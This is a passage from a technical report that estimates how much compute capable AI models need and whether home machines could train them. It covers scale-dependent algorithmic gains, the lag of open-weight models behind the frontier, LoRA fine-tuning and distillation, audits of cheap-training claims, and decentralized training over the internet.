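Gundlach and colleagues did find another gain that grows with scale, this time by calculation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Under the Chinchilla paper's rule, the training text grows about as fast as the model. Assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct, the gain from switching to the newer rule is:

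- 1.3 for a run of 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, a year's work for the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop
- 3.7 for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size of a notable run in 2023
- about 270 for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's

Using the new rule instead of the old one cuts the compute needed by about a fifth for the laptop owner and by more than 99% for the developer of a model like Grok 4.

Adding up all the changes at the 2023 scale gives a total gain of about 3,360.

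| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers balanced by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The two changes that depend on scale multiply to a gain of about 1,300, and the logarithm of 1,300 is 88% of the logarithm of the total gain, 3,360. Without those two changes, the gain would be only 2.6, which is less than a thousandth of the total, not 12% of it.

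The total of 3,360 is an extrapolation. The largest Transformer run used 29 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter. It took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which the ordinary laptop could do in about 14 hours. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves from there by nearly five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the way gains depend on scale may change at untested scales.

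Over such a wide range of compute, small errors in the exponents change the total a lot. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total could range from 485 to almost 36,000. The figure has also changed between versions of the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites 6,930 for the same years, about twice the current total.

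The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years working out how best to scale up Transformers and did little of this work for LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the difference.

The evidence is much stronger for the direction of the result than for its size. The Transformer's lead grows within the measured range, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain on a log scale in every version of the sensitivity test. The total gain of under 100-fold at small scale needs no long extrapolation, but it relies on other studies for the gains from data, tokens and mixture of experts.

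### What a laptop gains

Grok 4's training run used about 6.6 orders of magnitude more compute than a laptop provides in a year. If the gain from switching to Transformers doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, applying the gain at Grok 4's scale to the laptop would overstate it by very roughly a factor of 100 (2^6.6).

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods might have delivered a 20-fold gain over a decade. That is less than the 32-fold gain they expect from hardware in the same time if chips follow Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

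Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison at 10^18 FLOP, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 13 months with compute held at that level, and about every 7 months along the path of growing compute that developers followed. Even the slower rate overstates the gains still available on a laptop, because nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Anyone training a model on a laptop today already uses a Transformer.

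The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's lead widens with scale, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they keep a constant twofold advantage.

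The most useful study for home machines is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which would take the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop about a month. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

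At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text raised efficiency 12-fold, and switching to the 2025 model recipe raised it 3.7-fold. When Patel and Han changed both, efficiency grew about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so the improvements overlapped here too.

Over ten years, an improvement of 1.57 times a year reduces the compute needed about 90-fold, while 3 times a year reduces it about 59,000-fold. The lower rate may be too pessimistic, because Patel and Han tested only one recipe and one text collection a year and left out artificial training text. Harder tests, such as programming problems, might also have shown more progress. But the lower rate comes from runs of nearly the right size, so it doesn't require extrapolating from much larger models.

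Post-training may widen the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least some of the time. Forethought notes that small models often stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks reinforcement learning probably helps more at larger scales. Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with the size of the run.

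### Methods that favour small runs

In its discussion of Gundlach and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past gains favoured large runs because developers wanted methods for large runs. Companies had fast-growing amounts of compute, so they focused on methods that could use it. If a limit on compute lasted for years, researchers would have a strong reason to look for ways to improve small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The record of the past decade would then be a poor guide to what a determined group could achieve on small machines.

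The best evidence for this view comes from contests with a fixed target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the time needed to match the smallest GPT-2 on the same kind of hardware fell 35-fold in about two years, and the training text needed had already fallen 14-fold by early 2025. That is faster than Patel and Han's rate at a similar scale. Some of the speedup came from running the same arithmetic faster. Contestants could also start by adding well-known improvements to a plain copy of an old model, and they could tune everything for a single target. Still, a few dozen people found large savings in a small training run once they had a reason to look for them.

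Data selection is one method that may help small runs most. A small model has less room for what it learns, so useless text harms it more. Patel and Han suggest that a large model can absorb almost anything useful, and that strict filtering may hurt it by leaving so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

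The gain from mixture of experts is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 for a run of only 10^20 FLOP, which a laptop could complete in a year. It might be hard to get that gain on a home machine, though, because these models save computation by having many more parameters than they use at once, and all of them have to fit in memory.

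A new design might still help small runs as much as the Transformer helped large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Ho suspects that if powerful methods for small runs were easy to find, somebody would already have found them. His argument is weaker for methods that work only on small runs, because the companies with the most researchers have had little use for them.

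A breakthrough of that kind can't be predicted from a trend line, so a forecast for laptops should use the slower rates measured on small runs and treat a breakthrough as a separate possibility.

### Who gets ahead

Better methods can help small developers catch up and large ones pull ahead at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more people can reach it. The developers with the most compute can use the same improvements to go further, so they tend to discover new capabilities first.

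A better algorithm increases the ratio between a cluster and a laptop if its efficiency gain grows with scale, and leaves the ratio unchanged if the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and the cluster has seven orders of magnitude more compute, the laptop still benefits, but the cluster's gain is 2^7, or 128, times as large. Measured by the compute the old method would have needed for the same results, the cluster's lead grows from seven orders of magnitude to about nine.

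Mertens and colleagues found signs of both effects in their data. They used MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and adjusted the scores so that guessing earns 0%. The best score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, and compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Better methods mattered much more at a score of about 15%. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach that score fell about 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The ordinary laptop would need almost a thousand years for the earlier training run and about 20 for the later one. A desktop with an RTX 5090 could do the later run in about a year, if the model fitted in its memory.

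Mertens and colleagues' result for the frontier uses an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train. That figure is doubtful, as it is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run. But their conclusion would hold even if GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4. In their model, each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so the increase over Llama 2 would still explain nearly 90% of the improvement in the score. The later success of GPT-5 is a better reason to doubt the conclusion, because GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 and the study left out reasoning models.

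Small developers also tend to get less from each unit of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the typical small developer, and that Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Some small developers do far better than average. When the researchers included them, the minimum compute needed for the 15% score fell almost 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold.

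These efficiency figures reflect more than better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality data and larger "teacher" models among the possible reasons for a developer's advantage. A small model can learn from a teacher's output with very little compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

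## Cheap training that relies on compute spent elsewhere

When researchers report training a capable model for $50, that figure usually covers only the last step. Someone else had already used thousands of times as much compute to train the model they started from, and sometimes a second model that wrote the training text. A simpler form of this mistake is to assume that a home computer could have trained a strong model because it can run one.

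### What running a model at home shows

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, runs on a single RTX 5090 gaming card. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same card about 200 years at 40% utilization.

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI measured how far models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier. A model stored in 4-bit numbers takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, and the card also needs several gigabytes for the text the model is processing and for other software. This limits the RTX 4090 to models of about 28 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 to about 40 billion. Epoch AI then picked the best open-weight models under the limit, fitted one straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any size,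 and averaged the distance between the lines.

The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and a little over seven months on two sets of difficult exam questions. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI summarized that anyone with a top gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

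Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The long lag on LM Arena fits this warning because the site has no fixed questions to tune for, although developers can tune for user votes too. The size limit is also generous because it assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, while reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens in their output alone. At that length, the same formula gives a limit of only about 25 billion parameters for the RTX 5090.

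Epoch AI attributes the short lag partly to open-weight developers scaling up their training about as fast as the leading companies. People who run these models at home therefore benefit from the developers' larger clusters.

A more recent example is the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The gain came from better models that other people had trained.

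It is less clear how far home machines trail now. A September 2026 Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the best open model that fits on one graphics chip a score of 40, about 23 points below the best closed model. But the investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai*, reports a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for a gaming card. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September.

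### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than the ones that fit on a gaming card. On 3 December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extended the trend on a related index and projected that the lag would fall to zero on that same day, 3 December. He didn't put much faith in the result, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

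Other estimates of the lag depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its own index from January to May 2026, counting an open model as caught up once its score was statistically hard to distinguish from the older closed model's. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

The choice of questions matters even more. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. Part of the difference could come from faulty hosting. To keep the questions secret, people who run private tests often send open models to outside providers, and some run the models slightly wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two recent lags that fall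 in between: six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026).

Sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *how far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses only the Artificial Analysis index, finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank to two to three and a half months. Both could be right if developers have become better at preparing for public tests. All of these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use, and companies may have better models in-house.

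Some open-weight models are too large for people to run at home. The file for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090 cards. Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 datacenter chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Publishing the weights gives users the trained model but usually not the training data or code, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. Users can still modify the model by fine-tuning it, which is ordinary training that starts from the published parameters instead of random ones. Each token still requires six operations per parameter, but fine-tuning takes much less compute overall. The published parameters already encode the language and a great deal about the world, so fine-tuning may need only thousands or millions of tokens where the original run needed trillions.

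Memory is the harder problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters takes 224 GB, the combined memory of seven RTX 5090 cards.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, gets around this by leaving the original parameters frozen. A model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a typical matrix W might have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA adds a correction to it:

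new matrix = W + B × A

Here B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but together they contain only about 164,000 numbers, 0.6% as many as W. The program trains A and B and never changes W. Only A and B, called adapters, need gradients and running averages, and the frozen parameters can stay in 16-bit or even 4-bit form.

| What the machine does with a 14-billion-parameter model | Memory | Operations per token |
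|---|---|---|
| Run it at 4 bits | 8 GB | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| Train adapters on a 4-bit copy | 9 GB | 5.6 × 10^10 |
| Train adapters on a 16-bit copy | 29 GB | 5.6 × 10^10 |
| Fine-tune every parameter | 224 GB | 8.4 × 10^10 |

These figures leave out the memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. LoRA cuts memory here by a factor of up to 25 but computation by only about a third, because the program still has to run the whole model and pass the errors back through every layer. It only skips calculating corrections for the frozen parameters.

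Adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning when a model has a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning usually taught the model more, while adapters preserved more of what it could already do. A home machine can therefore give a large model a new specialism fairly easily, but adapters aren't a low-compute replacement for the original training.

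### Distillation

Fine-tuning requires good examples, and another model can write them. In the original form of distillation, a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to every possible next token. Most developers now instead give the teacher a set of questions, collect its answers, often with the reasoning written out, throw away the bad ones, and fine-tune the student on the rest. This works even when the teacher is a closed model, since it requires only the teacher's text.

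The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and several smaller models as students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results for students from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
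|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the smallest student scores within 14 points of its teacher, R1. On GPQA, which also requires a lot of knowledge, it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The MATH scores alone would therefore make distillation look far more successful at compressing R1 than it was.

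Anson Ho tentatively concludes in Epoch AI's newsletter that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. He also doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task, since developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning for that.

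The student also depends on access to the teacher. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on answers from its Claude models. According to Denain and Wu, it counted over 13 million exchanges for one of them, MiniMax. Ho thinks these could have supplied 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the text needed to distil R1. In September 2026, three US security agencies made a similar allegation about Moonshot and Kimi K3 in a joint advisory. Mozilla's report calls that allegation "asserted, and unshown". Companies that want to prevent this can limit their best models to selected customers or withhold them entirely.

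### Adding the missing compute back

The 14-billion-parameter student is a good example because estimates exist for every part of it. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for distillation. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating those tokens takes about 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion operations. Training the student on them takes 6 × 14 billion × 4 billion operations. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for the original training of Qwen2.5-14B and R1.

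| Step | FLOP | Time on an RTX 5090 at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 3.4 × 10^20 | 46 days |
| Writing the training text with R1 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 41 days |
| Training Qwen2.5-14B, the student's starting point | 1.6 × 10^24 | 600 years |
| Training R1, the teacher | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1,500 years |
| Total | 5.6 × 10^24 | 2,100 years |

The times cover arithmetic only. R1 is much too large for the card's memory, and fully fine-tuning the student would not fit either. Fine-tuning with adapters would fit and take about a month, though the student might learn less.

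Fine-tuning accounts for about 1/17,000 of the total compute, but it improved the model considerably. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-14B scores 64% on MMLU-Pro and the distilled version scores 74%, though some of that gain comes from reasoning at length before answering.

The total is still too low because the table leaves out the compute used for all the experiments at both companies, for the R1 answers that DeepSeek discarded, and for the part of Qwen2.5's training text that Alibaba generated with earlier and larger Qwen models.

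Whether to count the compute spent elsewhere depends on what the estimate is for. Somebody who wants a good model for a home computer can ignore it, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have already paid for the training and their models are free to download. A government worried about misuse can ignore it too. If a harmful skill is one month of fine-tuning away from a published model, it hardly matters who paid for the original training. But anyone claiming that capable AI doesn't need datacenters has to count all of it, because somebody has to train the base model before thousands of projects can build on it.

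### Four claims of cheap training

The next table lists four well-known claims. The FLOP figures for s1 and TinyZero are estimated from hardware time or cost, assuming an H100 rents for about $3 an hour. The compute used to train their base models, which the claims omit, is estimated at six operations per parameter per token, using the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5.

| Claim | Starting point | FLOP in the advertised run | Main omission |
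|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (2025), under $50 | Qwen2.5-32B | 10^19 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, plus the teacher |
| TinyZero (2025), under $30 | Qwen2.5-3B | under 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the base model |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), $5.6 million | Random values | 3.3 × 10^24 | Earlier research and experiments |
| nanochat (2026), $73 | Random values | 4.3 × 10^19 | Data filtering and failed experiments |

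A group from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1 in January 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. s1 beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition mathematics. It did less well in science, scoring 60% on GPQA according to Epoch AI, up from 47% for Qwen2.5-32B but well below the full o1's 75%.

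The small number of examples was the scientific point of s1, because it suggests that the base model could already do most of the reasoning and needed only to learn when to use it. The researchers chose the 1,000 questions from a set of about 59,000, all of which Gemini answered. For comparison, they also trained a model on the whole set, which took 394 chip-hours, more than 50 times as many as the publicized run on 1,000 questions.

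TinyZero, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without a teacher model. The training mainly used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a short program checked each answer. The model learned to try combinations, identify mistakes and start again, much as a far larger DeepSeek model had. Ten H100-hours would cost about $30. Reinforcement learning uses chips poorly, and Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for it, compared with 15–35% for ordinary training.

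The starting model mattered a lot. The TinyZero team found that a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters failed to learn to reason. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave the same Countdown training to a Qwen model and a similarly sized Llama model. Qwen improved far more, apparently because it already tended to check its work and backtrack. TinyZero showed, for one kind of puzzle, that a cheap run can strengthen a habit the model already learned from expensive training.

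DeepSeek-V3 differs because the company did train it from random values. Its technical report gives 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and estimates the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour. The chip time is plausible, since dividing Epoch AI's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by it gives 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, about a third of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilization was closer to a sixth.

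Some readers mistook $5.6 million for the price of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on research computing, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, the total would have been $25 million to $58 million. Many people also applied the figure to R1, which came out a month later and needed further training on top of V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months, and a home computer with one RTX 5090 would need around 1,250 years to do the same training.

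The 2026 claim, the nanochat run that matched GPT-2 in 24 H100-hours, is the strongest. It started from random values, but it benefited from a larger model. The January record used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from the AI company Hugging Face. To build it, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B grade more than 400,000 pages, trained a small classifier on the grades and ran the classifier over the rest of the collection. That last step alone took about 6,000 H100-hours, 250 times as many as the nanochat run. Many other developers use the same collection, so counting all of that compute toward nanochat would be unfair. Still, OpenAI didn't have a model like Llama to sort its web pages in 2019, and some of the fall in cost since then comes from using existing models to select training data.

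### Checking a claim

- Did training start from random values? If it didn't, add the compute of the base model, which is often more than everything else combined.
- Did another model write, grade or select the training data? A run can start from random values and still learn mostly from a teacher.
- Which chips did the work, how many, and for how many hours? A dollar figure hides this, and "a single machine" may mean a server with eight H100s.
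- At what precision did they run? Without this, nobody can convert hours on one chip into hours on another.
- How many runs came before the one in the headline, including those that failed?
- How broad is the ability? A model may match the frontier on Countdown or competition mathematics and still know very little.
- How old is the model in the comparison? Matching GPT-2 in 2026 means matching a seven-year-old model.

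If somebody trained a broadly capable model on a home computer, starting from random values and using text that no larger model had written or sorted, and published the hours it took and the failed attempts, that would show that a home machine can reach that level of capability without relying on compute from a cluster. It would also put an upper limit on the compute required, which researchers could compare directly with what a laptop delivers in a year. They still would not know how much more compute the next level takes.

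## Training across many small machines

Enough home machines might together match a cluster. Colossus 2, the largest datacenter of late 2026, has a 16-bit peak of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching that would take 110 million ordinary laptops at 10^13 FLOP/s each, or 5.2 million RTX 5090 gaming cards, assuming equal utilization. The cards would draw about 3 GW, three times as much as Colossus 2's computing hardware.

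Manufacturers sell well over 100 million laptops a year, so enough laptops exist, although many are slower than 10^13 FLOP/s. It is much less certain that 5 million RTX 5090s exist. Owners have pooled only a tiny share of either. Salad, a company that rents out idle home graphics cards, lists more than 60,000 active cards a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. Even if all of them were RTX 5090s, their combined peak would be about 1% of Colossus 2's.

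Adding up speeds also assumes that the machines don't slow each other down. This is true when each has a separate job, such as running a finished model for a different customer. In training, they all have to improve the same model, so they must keep exchanging results.

### One update over a home connection

In the simplest method, every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After each step, the machines average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a set of corrections takes up 40 GB at 32 bits per parameter.

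Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, sending a 40 GB update takes 89 minutes. Servers inside a cluster exchange tens of gigabytes per second, and at 40 GB per second the same update takes one second.

A common way of averaging updates requires each machine to send about twice as much data as the update contains, which brings the sending time to three hours per step. Training the model on 200 billion tokens, in batches of 8.4 million, takes about 24,000 steps. The machines would spend eight years just sending updates, however fast their chips were. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and got 5,000 years.

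Memory is another obstacle, since each machine would need 160 GB to train its copy, five times what an RTX 5090 has.

The amount of text in each training step also limits the number of copies. Epoch AI assumes in its calculation that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 63 million tokens per step. Split among 5.2 million cards, that is 12 tokens each, but a stretch of training text is usually thousands of tokens long. With stretches of 4,096 tokens, there is enough text for about 15,000 copies, so about 340 cards would have to share each copy.

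### Communicating less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets the copies drift apart for a while. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

1. Every machine, or group of closely linked machines, starts from the same parameters.
2. Each trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, often 30 to 500.
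3. Each subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to find its total change.
4. The system averages these changes and uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which improves the result.
5. Everyone starts again from the updated model.

If the machines exchange data every 100 steps instead of after every one, they send a hundredth as much. But the result differs from ordinary training, because each copy of the model spends most of its time improving parameters that the other copies have already changed.

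Charles and colleagues found that training with eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% over ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than with ordinary training. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight hurts performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of 6. This is a very rough guess, since Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies and the increase in loss shrank as models grew.

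### Compressing the updates

The machines can also make each update smaller. Covenant-72B, a model that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet, used particularly strong compression. Each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each number sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, which shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

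Each participant recorded what it had left out of an update and added most of it to the next one, so small changes in a consistent direction were eventually sent. With this compression, the update for a 10-billion-parameter model is about 270 megabytes, which a home connection could send in 36 seconds. If the machines exchanged updates every 30 steps, sending would take an average of just over a second per step.

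In Covenant AI's scheme, each participant must also download every other participant's update, so the download grows with the number of participants. For 20 participants and 72 billion parameters, it comes to about 37 GB per round. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second, but 37 GB would take about ten minutes at that speed. The reported time would make sense if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, which is far faster than most home connections.

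Machines can hide some of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they continue training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) combines this with 4-bit updates. Epoch AI estimates that the total reduction in required bandwidth is about a hundredfold compared with the simplest method.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) deals with machines that fail or fall behind. The system waits for updates from a minimum number of copies of the model, then continues without the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training spent 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue on the remaining chips. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. Google designed the method for datacenters, and home machines would drop out far more often than once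 a year.

### Splitting the model

A model too large for one machine can be split by layers across several. The first machine runs a stretch of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next. After the last machine finishes, corrections are sent back through the machines in reverse order. If several machines hold the same layers, they still have to keep their copies similar.

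The company Pluralis Research used this approach for Pluralis-8B, which it trained in May and June 2026. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that each handover would normally send 4,096 tokens with 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits per number, that is 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. They designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token were enough to reconstruct all 5,120, which cut the time to about 0.03 seconds.

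This compression loses no information during the handover, but it restricts what the layers can compute. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion.

With larger models, the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting, because doubling a model's width doubles the data in each handover but quadruples the computation between handovers. But larger models also need more machines per copy, and every extra handover adds a delay. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 500 RTX 5090s.

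### The largest runs over the internet

The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B in the next table come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token, while Pluralis measured its own figure.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s in total |
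| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At most 20 at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time and 44 run by Pluralis |

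INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B ran on datacenter chips. The B200 is the generation after the H100, and few people have a server with eight B200s at home. These runs show that widely separated servers can train a model together over the internet, but they don't show that home computers can.

Covenant-72B is still an advance in quality. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, it scored 67.1%, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacenter on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B.

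0G Labs (2026) says it trained a bigger model, with 107 billion parameters, over ordinary 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, and it began a public retraining in March 2026. Parameter count alone doesn't show how much training a model received, so this claim can't be ranked against the others by FLOP.

Pluralis-8B comes closest to training on home machines. Pluralis excluded the most powerful datacenter chips. Of the 330 outside machines that took part over the 40 days, 55% had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 22% had L40S datacenter cards, and the rest had workstation cards. Every machine needed at least 80 GB of main memory, which rules out nearly all laptops. Many of the gaming cards were probably in servers rather than homes, since the median machine had 504 GB.

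Pluralis also ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the total computing power, and it kept four more in each of the five middle parts. Avraham and colleagues report that about a hundred machines worked at any one time and that Pluralis's own were in a datacenter. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) instead describes the run as using thousands of graphics chips, entirely outside a corporate datacenter.

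Those hundred or so machines had a combined peak of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about the same as 40 H100s, and achieved 24% utilization. For each unit of peak speed, they processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Matching Colossus 2 running at 40% utilization would take nearly 9 million RTX 5090s running at 24%, not 5.2 million.

Once a machine met the 200-megabit minimum, delay mattered more than connection speed. Machines with the slowest response times processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the fastest, although they also tended to have slower cards.

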